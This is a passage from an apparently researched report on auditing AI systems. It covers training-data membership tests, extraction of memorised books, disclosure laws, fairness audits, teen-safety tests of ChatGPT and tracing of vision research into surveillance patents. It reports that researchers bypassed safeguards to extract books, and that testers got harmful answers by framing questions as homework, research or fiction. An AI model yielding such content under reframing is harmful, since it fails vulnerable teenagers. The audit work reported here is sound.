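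Newer documents are a flawed substitute because they differ in subject and style. An author's unpublished drafts look like a better comparison, but other sites quote and discuss the published version, and the model may have learned from those pages rather than from the published text itself.

A developer could use such weaknesses in court to discredit an auditor. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag unseen items that closely resemble a training item, so the developer would only need to run the same test on a few lookalikes. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a method for testing images may seem reliable for one owner and still produce false claims when many owners test the same model. At a false positive rate of 1%, about ten of every thousand owners whose work was never used would wrongly accuse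 the developer.

A negative result does not clear a developer either. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tests become much less reliable when the model was trained on a reworded version of the original text.

Banaei and colleagues built the comparison that Zhang and colleagues call impossible, but only because the model's developer had published nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues' objection seems right for a single document and a closed commercial model. A claim about a large collection is more likely to succeed, provided the owner has comparable texts that the developer could not have obtained, directly or through quotation.

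Owners who plan ahead have a better option. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random nine-digit number to each article before publication. The auditor ranks all N = 1 billion possible numbers by the model's loss, and concludes that the article was used only if its number is among the k with the lowest loss. If the model was not trained on the article, the number's rank is random, so the false positive rate is at most k/N. For example, a number would rank in the top 1,000 by chance at most once in a million times. The auditor does not need to know what else is in the training data. But the method does not work for articles already published, and it may not detect a number that appeared only once in training.

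### What reproduced text proves

A model sometimes memorises parts of its training data, storing them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Extraction means getting the model to output memorised text. A word-for-word match with a long enough passage is strong evidence that the passage, or a near copy, was in the training data.

By convention, a match is long enough if it has at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show why shorter matches mislead. They tested the largest OLMo 2 model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation may be text the model could predict without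 having seen it. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the later ones. The 0.04% came from a single later passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

They propose making this comparison part of every claim. The auditor scores a set of comparable unseen passages by the probability that the model generates them, and claims memorisation only for a passage that outscores nearly all of these. With 5,000 unseen passages and a tolerated false positive rate of 1%, a passage would have to beat the 50th-highest score. The false positive rate is not guaranteed if the comparison passages are a poor match. Membership inference has the same weakness, but memorised passages can score many orders of magnitude above unseen ones, which leaves more room for an imperfect match.

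*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a paper that reported models reproducing up to 85–90% of some books. That figure counted matches of as few as five words, and the researchers had given the models detailed summaries of the passages, which could leak the wording. Cooper accepts that some of the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, are genuine. Prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the paper in copyright cases, but its headline figure can't support such a case without a test on books the models never saw.

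Even a valid match does not show which copy of a text the developer used or whether the developer had a licence. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The model still reproduced a few passages from one such book, but these were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible, that appear widely on the web.

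Finding no match proves even less about whether a developer used a text. The same researchers tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book and *1984*. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in the same training collection, but the researchers could extract less than 0.4% of it from any of the models. Kadrey was one of the authors who sued Llama's developer, Meta, and an auditor who relied on extraction alone would have had almost no evidence that Meta had used his book.

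Commercial products also have safeguards that hide what their models have memorised. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four products in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect refusal more than a lack of memorised text. For most of the books they tried, the researchers recovered 10% or less.

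A near-exact reproduction of an image is likewise good evidence that the original was in the training data, but a picture in a similar style is not. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* also warns that a picture's presence in the data does not show that it influenced a particular output.

Courts disagree on whether a model can contain an infringing copy of its training data. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that memorised text inside a model can be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the court in the Stable Diffusion case held that the model's weights were not infringing copies. In one country, a passage the model reproduces could therefore prove that the model contains an infringing copy, while in another it could prove only that the developer used the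 data.

### What courts and disclosure laws reveal

The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic* and did not depend on tests of a model. A group of authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over its use of their books. In 2025 the court ruled that the training itself was lawful, relying entirely on documents and the company's admissions, as Ertan and colleagues point out. Anthropic settled the remaining claim, that it had obtained books from pirate collections, for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the settlement received final approval on 20 July 2026 and also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated datasets and certify that it trained no deployed model on them.

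Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and most people with a complaint will never see a company's files. Disclosure laws make some information public, but in far less detail.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed transparency duties on providers of general-purpose models (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Harms*). One duty is to publish a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's template, providers name large public datasets, describe licensed and other private data in general terms, and list the websites that supplied the most content to their own crawlers. The list must cover the top 10% of domains by volume, or a smaller number for small companies. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began, so a missing summary for an older model is not yet a breach.

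California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. In it, they must list the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points and the collection period. They must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed any of it. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces developers to give up trade secrets.

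Suppose someone's résumé is in the CommonPool image dataset. If a developer's EU summary named CommonPool, that person or an auditor could search the dataset and find the résumé. If the developer had instead collected it from a small website with its own crawler, the site would probably fall outside the top 10% and not appear in the summary. A California summary might reveal only that the data includes personal information. Neither law requires a list of pages or individual works, and neither summary would show that the résumé had affected the model's output. An auditor can use the summaries to decide which public dataset to examine next, but cannot trace a harm with them alone.

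*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that developers resist disclosing more mainly because of trade secrets and privacy. Ertan and colleagues add that developers also want to limit their legal exposure. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the records themselves, but a poor one for withholding the names of the sources. The concern about trade secrets is stronger, since good data is expensive to find and clean. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers disclose and justify where their data came from, how they acquired and cleaned it, and how it is balanced between groups of people. They also caution against expecting too much from the data, because the same hiring records can produce a discriminatory model or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses them.

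A more forceful answer is to make secrecy a legal disadvantage. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes a rule for models trained on the output of other models. If a court has found that the first model's training was unlawful, the burden of proof would shift to the party with easy access to the evidence about a model's origins, normally the developer. An author would not have to reconstruct a secret dataset, but only after someone had won a case about the first model.

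### Proving facts about the data without publishing it

Anthropic's certificate is the company's own statement. Researchers have proposed ways for an outsider to check such statements while the data stays private.

The method that needs the fewest resources is to check a record made during training. Chen and colleagues describe systems that hash every piece of data as it enters the training pipeline, so an auditor can later hash a disputed passage and look for a match. As with image files, an exact hash misses altered copies. The auditor also has to trust that the developer recorded everything, because the list of hashes alone does not show that the model was trained on exactly that data.

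Re-running the training would close this gap. An auditor could start from a saved copy of the model, repeat a stretch of training on the recorded data, and check that the result matches the developer's next saved copy. The auditor would have to see the data, but the public would not. Re-running can be expensive. Banaei and colleagues could afford to repeat the 50-billion-token stage of a small model's training, but not the 4 trillion tokens that came before it.

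A zero-knowledge proof would keep the data secret even from the auditor. The developer first publishes a short code that commits it to a fixed dataset, then proves mathematically that the agreed training procedure, applied to that dataset, produces this exact model. With a further proof, the developer could show that a particular file is not in the dataset. Such proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. Kaizen, a 2024 research system, needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, the 23,852 steps in the OLMo stage would take more than eight months, and OLMo 2 1B is about 100 times larger than the classifier.

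## How auditors test a model from the outside

The training data alone doesn't show how a finished system treats people, so an outside auditor can send the system queries and record its answers. This is called black-box testing because the auditor doesn't see the model's internal workings. Most such audits use one of three designs.

| Design | Question it answers | Valid when |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | How often is the system wrong about each group? | The auditor knows the right answers and has enough cases from every group |
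| Paired inputs | Does changing this one attribute change the result? | Nothing else differs between the two inputs |
| Simulated users | What does the live product do for a customer like this? | The product treats test accounts like real ones |

### Gender Shades and the balanced test set

The best-known audit with a balanced test set is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Each program guessed from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman.

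Existing collections of test photographs had too few people from some groups. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. Each of the four combinations of skin type and gender made up 21% to 30% of the set.

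| Error rate | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Microsoft's software had an overall error rate of 6.3%, but it was wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five. The overall rate depends on who is in the test set. With the same error rates for each group but IJB-A's mix of people, it would have been about 2.2%, and Microsoft could have truthfully advertised nearly 98% accuracy. Splitting the results by gender alone also hides much of the problem, since the error rate for all women was 10.7%.

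To check whether poorer photographs from the African countries explained the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone. The software still did worse on darker faces. Official portraits are well lit and their subjects face the camera, so these error rates do not apply directly to other images, such as security footage. The audit also could not show why the software failed, because the companies had not disclosed their training data.

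### How many cases an audit needs

The gaps in *Gender Shades* were so large that about 270 darker-skinned women were plenty. Smaller gaps need far more cases. If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true error rates, the usual approximation for the number of cases per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For error rates of 5% and 7%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 cases per group. Four groups of that size would need about 8,800 photographs, seven times as many as Buolamwini and Gebru collected.

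The number of cases needed in each group is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the groups' rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Telling a rate of 5% from one of 6% takes more than 8,000 cases per group. An auditor who tests 200 people from each group and finds no significant difference has shown only that the gap is probably not very large.

### Two fairness measures, two verdicts

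To calculate error rates, auditors need to know the right answer for every case. Many audits of hiring or lending instead compare outcomes, which are easier to observe. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher. The four-fifths rule sets a threshold of 0.8 for this ratio.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool decides whom to invite to an interview.

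| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and invited | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified and invited | 4 | 6 |
| Total invited | 52 | 38 |

The demographic parity gap is 52% − 38%, or 14 percentage points. The impact ratio is 38/52, or 0.73, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

A different measure, equal opportunity, compares only qualified applicants. The tool invited 48 of 60 qualified men and 32 of 40 qualified women, which is 80% of each group, so by this measure it treats them equally. Inviting four more women would raise the impact ratio to 0.81, enough to pass the four-fifths rule. But if all four were qualified, the tool would fail equal opportunity, because it would invite 90% of qualified women and only 80% of qualified men.

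Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved in 2016 that some fairness measures, including those in the example, conflict except in special cases. If two groups differ in the share of people who are qualified, an imperfect system cannot give both groups the same error rates and also make its selections equally reliable for both. In the example, the error rates match, but 92% of the invited men are qualified, compared with 84% of the invited women.

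The dispute over the reoffending score that ProPublica's journalists analysed arose from the same conflict. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and both claims were broadly correct.

The gap and the ratio between two groups' selection rates can lead to different conclusions. Selection rates of 5% and 3% give a gap of two points but a ratio of 0.6, which fails. Rates of 95% and 80% give a gap of 15 points and a ratio of 0.84, which passes, although the second group's rejection rate is four times as high.

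An auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results and explain the choice. Equal opportunity looks like the better standard for hiring, but it depends on who decided which applicants were qualified. If the employer relied on old performance reviews that undervalued women, the tool could pass the test while still undervaluing them. The impact ratio doesn't depend on who was judged qualified, so it is more useful when the auditor distrusts the employer's records.

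### Paired inputs

The men and women may have differed in ways other than gender, so a difference in selection rates does not show that the tool reacted to gender. An auditor can rule out those other differences with a paired test, which involves submitting the same application twice and changing only the name. Researchers used the same method when they answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs.

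Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 such pairs. The tool accepts both versions of 250 CVs and rejects both versions of 690. It accepts only the man's version of 40 and only the woman's version of 20. The 940 pairs with matching results give no evidence about the direction of any bias. If the name made no difference, the other 60 should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

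The tool accepted 29% of the men's versions and 27% of the women's, an impact ratio of 0.93. This is well above the 0.8 needed to pass the four-fifths rule, despite good evidence that the tool treats some women worse because of their names. An auditor comparing separate groups of men and women would need about 7,900 people in each to have a good chance of detecting the same two-point gap.

Language models suit this method because an auditor can send them thousands of paired queries cheaply. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people in situations such as negotiating the price of a car. The advice was less favourable for names common among women and racial minorities, and least favourable for names common among Black women. The differences largely disappeared when the prompt included a relevant number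 for the model to start from, so the result of a paired test may depend on how the auditor words the rest of the query.

A name may also suggest someone's age or social class, so the auditor should use many names for each group. Changing only the name leaves other clues in place. A tool that marks down CVs with career breaks or women's sports teams could treat both CVs in every pair the same and still reject more women.

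### Simulated teenagers on ChatGPT

Auditors often use test sets and paired inputs to examine the model alone. A consumer chatbot also has age settings, filters and alerts for parents, which outsiders usually test by opening accounts and acting as customers.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaigning research group known until 2026 as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested ChatGPT in October 2026 and published its findings in November as *Safety Not Found*. Brinsa (2026) describes the method in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The researchers opened four accounts on the free version of ChatGPT, one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada. They registered every user as 13 years old, linked each account to a parent's account and waited at least a day. From 13 to 16 October, they asked the same 30 questions from each account, starting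 a new conversation for every question. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm.

The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 questions that had produced a safe answer, often presenting it as homework, research or fiction. This produced another 49 harmful answers, bringing the total to 98 of 120 (82%). OpenAI paused the Irish teenager's account partway through, and the researchers counted its unfinished attempts as safe.

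According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), an answer counted as harmful if it contained information that could enable harmful behaviour, or if it encouraged or normalised that behaviour. Many of the answers counted as harmful also included warnings or crisis resources. The rule is defensible for 13-year-olds, but a stricter or looser one would have changed the count.

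The test shows that ChatGPT's safeguards failed many times on accounts that OpenAI had every reason to treat as children's. The researchers chose the questions, but this hardly weakens the finding, because a promise to protect teenagers in a crisis applies above all to the hard questions. Even a few clear failures show that the protection is unreliable.

The 41% is not the rate at which real teenagers get harmful answers. That rate depends on how often they ask such questions and how often ChatGPT fails given the way they word them, and the test measured neither. If one teenage conversation in 1,000 raised one of these subjects, and ChatGPT failed in 41% of those, about 0.04% of teenage conversations would include a harmful answer. With so many users, that could still affect many children.

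The figure is also less precise than it would be with 120 independent answers, because the researchers asked the same 30 questions four times. Independent answers would give a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 50%. If ChatGPT tended to fail on the same questions in every country, the test would be closer to a sample of 30, with an interval of 23% to 58%. Even the wider interval applies only to questions like the ones the researchers wrote.

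The 82% figure needs a more careful reading because the follow-up could only raise it. The researchers retried the safe answers but not the harmful ones, some of which might have been safe on a second attempt. Repetition alone can also produce harmful answers. If every attempt had a 10% chance of a harmful answer, ten attempts would produce at least one about 65% of the time. The figure therefore reflects what a persistent user can obtain, and does not separate the effect of the disguise from the effect of retrying.

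According to Brinsa, OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that the method is not applied consistently across AI products. This is a fair objection to using the figures to call ChatGPT worse than its rivals, but it does not explain why ChatGPT gave these answers to accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

### The Common Sense Media assessment

A second group, the Youth AI Safety Institute at the non-profit Common Sense Media, had just tested the same product. On 7 October 2026 it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) examined features that OpenAI had launched on 18 August for users aged 13 to 17.

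| | Center for Countering Digital Harm | Youth AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Test dates | 13–16 October | 13 July–17 August; 25 August–28 September |
| Location of accounts | US, UK, Ireland, Canada | US |
| Size | 120 first answers, plus follow-ups | More than 4,000 prompts |
| Main question about answers | Did the answer contain harmful content? | Did the answer refer the teenager to help when needed? |
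| Alerts to parents | Three, on two of four parent accounts | None in a dedicated test of more than a dozen new accounts; four in the main tests |

The institute's design was stronger in two ways. Before the tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, so the testers had a standard that did not depend on ChatGPT's answers. The testers also ran the same prompts before and after the launch to see what the new features had changed.

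After the launch, ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 23% of the 201 cases, down from 33%. It offered some kind of help, such as a hotline or a named professional, in 74%, down from 77%. It suggested a trusted adult in 94%, up from 87%.

With 201 prompts, treating the two rounds as separate samples gives a margin of error of about eight or nine points on the before-and-after difference. By that measure, the fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance, while the fall in hotlines is just large enough to take seriously. A paired test may be more precise because both rounds used the same prompts. The three-point change matters less than the failure to offer any help in a quarter of the cases that needed it.

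A chatbot can also give too many referrals. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though experts judged that none of them needed one. A test that counted only missing referrals would give a high score to a chatbot that added a hotline number to every answer.

The institute also compared accounts registered as 13 and 17 years old and found no meaningful difference in their treatment. This amounts to a paired test inside a live product. In another test, the institute used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send messages that mentioned middle school and stated that the user was 13. After about 1,000 prompts over seven days, ChatGPT had acknowledged the stated age but had not switched on the teenage protections.

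The two groups' results on parental alerts are harder to reconcile. The institute opened more than a dozen new accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on each for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. In its main tests, which ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one conversation is.

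OpenAI objected that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The company had told the institute that a parent's account must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. The institute replied that it had linked some of its accounts for longer, and stood by its interpretation. It did not say how many accounts, so readers cannot judge the objection.

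In the Center for Countering Digital Harm's test, the researchers had waited at least a day. The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, so an alert does not always require weeks of account history. But the American and Canadian parents received nothing, and the three-hour delay cannot explain that. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the alerts are unreliable, but they do not show why.

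The centre overstated its alert findings. In its press release, published by Newsroom America as *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), it said that ChatGPT had failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That is true if every harmful conversation should trigger its own alert. But two of the four parents received at least one warning, though none received one about eating disorders or drugs.

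Both groups have interests that could bias their findings. The centre campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, and Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News reports. But their interests differ, which makes their agreement on the main point more convincing.

### Why tests are hard to repeat

An audit of a commercial AI product can be hard to repeat because the system may have changed since the first test. The companies whose products Buolamwini and Gebru tested soon released new versions, and re-tests of those versions found smaller gaps.

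Model updates also complicate comparisons over time. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September, so some of the differences may not be due to the new teenage features. Running the mental-health prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped separate the two causes. A similar change on adult and teenage accounts would suggest that the model was responsible, while a change on teenage accounts alone would suggest that the new features were. The distinction matters for accountability because updating the model and adding teenage features are separate decisions by the developer.

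Two people may be using different versions of the same product on the same day. OpenAI introduced the teenage features gradually, so the testers had to confirm that each account had them. ChatGPT interrupted one simulated mental-health crisis with a request that the tester compare two answers from "a new version". Companies routinely try out versions on some of their users this way, so an auditor with a handful of accounts may not know which version produced a result.

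Regional differences are also hard to test. In the October test, alerts reached the two parents in Europe but not the two in North America. With only one account per country, chance is a reasonable explanation. If alerts had reached two of the four parents at random, they would have been the two European ones one time in six. Testing whether region matters would take many accounts in each country, preferably with the same settings and the same questions on the same days.

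Auditors can also simulate a location. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested OpenAI's system for reporting harmful content with an account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin. It used a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. This method costs little, but the product may use other signals to work out where someone is.

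Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time, because it generates its words partly at random. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time. Sending the prompt 20 times would produce at least one harmful answer about 88% of the time. *Fake friend* (2025), an earlier test of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, sent each of 60 prompts 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful, or 53%.

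Those repetitions give a much steadier figure for the 60 prompts but are little guide to how the model would answer others. The researchers also sent the prompts through OpenAI's interface for software developers, which makes it practical to repeat a prompt many times but bypasses the account settings and parental alerts that the 2026 test was meant to check. The fall from 53% to 41% does not show that ChatGPT became safer, because the researchers had changed both the prompts and the way they reached the model.

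An auditor who expects a dispute should keep the full conversations, with the date, the account's age and settings, and any version number the product displays. Others can then check the auditor's judgements, even if they can no longer reproduce the answers. The institute had several experts review the answers but did not calculate how often its raters agreed, so a reader cannot tell how much its scores depended on who did the rating.

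## How auditors follow research and datasets into products

A test of a live product can show that it harms people, but not which research, data or earlier models went into it. Auditors can sometimes trace those connections by starting with a published paper, dataset or model and looking for later work that cites, copies or builds on it. Some of these links are much better evidence than others.

| Link | What it shows | What it leaves open |
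|---|---|---|
| A paper cites a dataset | The researchers knew of the dataset | Whether they used it |
| A patent cites a paper | Someone connected the paper with an invention | Whether the invention depends on the paper, and whether anyone built it |
| A new dataset contains files from an old one | The old files are still in circulation | Who trained a model on them |
| A new model builds on an older one | The new model depends on the older one | What people do with the new model |

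### From computer-vision papers to patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) asked how much research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, leads to technology for watching people. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025. The researchers collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from the field's most influential conference, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, and used an existing citation database to find more than 23,000 patents that cite them. A manual check showed that over 99% of the database's links were correct but that it had captured only 78% of the real ones, so the patent count is probably too low.

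Six members of the team read 100 papers published since 2010 and, for each, one patent that cites it. They went through every document line by line, including the figures, and recorded the most specific kind of human data that the technology handles. Half of the documents had more than one reader, and the readers settled disagreements by discussion.

| Most specific data the technology handles | Papers | Patents |
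|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Spaces people use, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal traces, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| **All human data** | **90%** | **86%** |
| Unspecified, such as "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

With 100 documents of each type, the margin of error on the totals is six or seven percentage points. The readers also found that many documents obscure their connection to people. One paper claims to improve object classification and never mentions humans in its text, but tiny labels in its first figure include "person" and "person sitting".

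The team could not read all 23,000 patents, so it searched them for words that pointed to human data, which it had listed during the close reading. The team inspected ten random patents containing each word and dropped the word if it often meant something else, such as "store", which can mean a shop but usually refers to computer memory. The final list has 57 terms, including "surveillance", "prisoner", "facial recognition", "pedestrian", "street", "purchase", "office" and "hand". A patent counted as a surveillance patent if it contained any of these terms.

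By this rule, more than 11,000 patents were surveillance patents. Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% for papers from the 1990s to 79% for those from the 2010s. This comparison excludes papers from 2018 and 2019 because a patent usually appears three or four years after the paper it cites.

The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the two decades, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of that growth reflects a general increase in the number of papers cited by any patent, from 664 to 2,327.

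Kalluri and colleagues also tested whether a few institutions accounted for the connection to surveillance. They looked at every institution, country and subfield with at least ten papers cited in patents. In 74% of the institutions, 83% of the countries and 69% of the subfields, most of those papers were cited in a surveillance patent. If the word list is sound, this is good evidence that the connection extends across the whole field.

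### How broad is "surveillance"?

Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance broadly, as gathering, extracting or attending to data that can be connected to other people. One of the papers they counted as handling human data describes a method for dividing a scene into objects and illustrates it with a picture of an office. Another describes a way to search for images by drawing a sketch, for instance of someone's clothing.

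Scholars disagree about what counts as surveillance. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) contrasts a neutral definition, under which any attention to a person can be surveillance, with a negative one that requires potential or actual harm, coercion or unequal power. A car that detects pedestrians so it can brake fits the first definition but hardly the second.

Luca Soldaini, who co-wrote the study, answered this objection in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. Soldaini said that self-driving cars also collect images of people without their consent, and that police have asked for the footage. This is a good reason to worry about the cars but a weaker reason to blame research on pedestrian detection, because a car that stored its video would create the same record without detecting anyone.

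A narrower definition gives a very different picture. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, counted only papers on six tasks:

- recognising faces;
- recognising the same person across different images;
- recognising actions;
- recognising emotions;
- counting crowds;
- detecting attempts to fool face recognition.

They found these tasks in 5.5% of about 260,000 English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019, and the share hardly changed over those years.

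The gap between 5.5% and 90% comes partly from the definition and partly from which papers each study examined. Acharya and colleagues counted papers from the whole field, while Kalluri and colleagues closely read only papers cited by patents, so the 90% does not apply to computer-vision research in general. Acharya and colleagues call their count conservative because it leaves out general tasks such as object detection, which can serve surveillance as well as many other purposes. Their figure is the better guide to how much research focuses on watching people, while the 90% better reflects how much commercially relevant research someone could use for that purpose.

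### Errors in the word list

A word list can flag the wrong patents, because "face" can mean the side of a cube and "hand" appears in "on the other hand". Inspecting ten patents per word would catch only the worst cases. If 20% of the patents containing a word used it in an irrelevant sense, a sample of ten would miss all of them about 11% of the time.

Small errors also add up over 57 terms. If each term had an independent 2% chance of appearing by accident in an unrelated patent, the chance of at least one appearing would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁷, or about 68%. Kalluri and colleagues give no error rate for the whole list, although they could have estimated one by testing the list on the 100 patents they had read.

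The list can also miss patents, and by the researchers' definition it probably misses more than it wrongly includes. The readers judged that 86% of the patents in their sample handled human data, but the list flagged only about half of all the patents. The two groups are not quite comparable because the sample covered only patents that cite papers from 2010 onwards.

The rule for counting papers creates another difficulty, because a paper counts as used in surveillance if even one patent citing it is flagged. If the list flagged half of all patents at random, a paper with one citing patent would have a 50% chance of being counted, and a paper with three would have an 87.5% chance. The rise from 50% to 79% could therefore partly reflect changes in how many patents cite each paper, or in how long those patents are. Comparing papers with the same number of citing patents would help settle this.

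Paper titles provide further evidence of a real shift towards people. The researchers found that words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of titles from the 1990s, while "person" and "action" were typical of those from the 2010s. This result does not depend on patents or on the word list.

The corpus also ends in 2020, and the comparison between decades effectively ends with papers from 2017. It predates today's image generators and chatbots that can interpret pictures, so it cannot show whether research behind those systems follows the same pattern.

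### Patents and products

Researchers often treat patents as a sign of commercial use. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025), for example, takes a technology's presence in patent applications as evidence that companies are adopting it in products. But companies patent many inventions they never build, and a patent may cite a paper only to describe what was already known.

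In *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*, Li and Bu (2026) used language models to classify 1,544 citations of patents in scientific papers by purpose. Some papers had adopted the patented technology, but others mentioned it as background, for comparison or to criticise it. Li and Bu conclude that a citation alone does not show that knowledge passed from one document to the other.

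The same caution applies to patents that cite papers. An auditor could check whether the patent mentions the paper in its background section or relies on it to explain how the invention works. Kalluri and colleagues read 100 pairs of papers and patents closely enough to do this, but they recorded what data each technology handles and how, not what role the citation plays. Their phrase "used in surveillance patents" is therefore stronger than their evidence supports.

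Patents are especially useful as evidence because applicants describe the intended uses in their own words. One patent in the sample proposes automated patrols of the borders between the United States and its neighbours, so its owner could not credibly call surveillance an unforeseen misuse. But the researchers whose paper the patent cites may not have intended that use.

Garcia and Katirai listed 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and searched company websites, news reports and six public databases for military or surveillance work. They found such work for 44% of the sponsors, and about 30% of that group did not disclose it publicly. This is better evidence of business activity than a patent, but it does not connect a company's products to any particular paper. They say that tracing research to a specific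 product is often impossible without a whistleblower, because the necessary records are not public.

One of Garcia and Katirai's cases comes close to tracing research into a product. In 2020 a workshop on fair face recognition held a competition, with 151 participants, to reduce errors related to gender and skin colour, the kind of error that *Gender Shades* had exposed. AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company, provided the prize money and labelled the images. According to Garcia and Katirai, the company's main clients include Israeli authorities, and its systems operate across the Occupied Palestinian Territory. More accurate recognition of darker-skinned people would be useful to such a company, but Garcia and Katirai do not show that it used any of the winning methods in its products.

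### How the field responded

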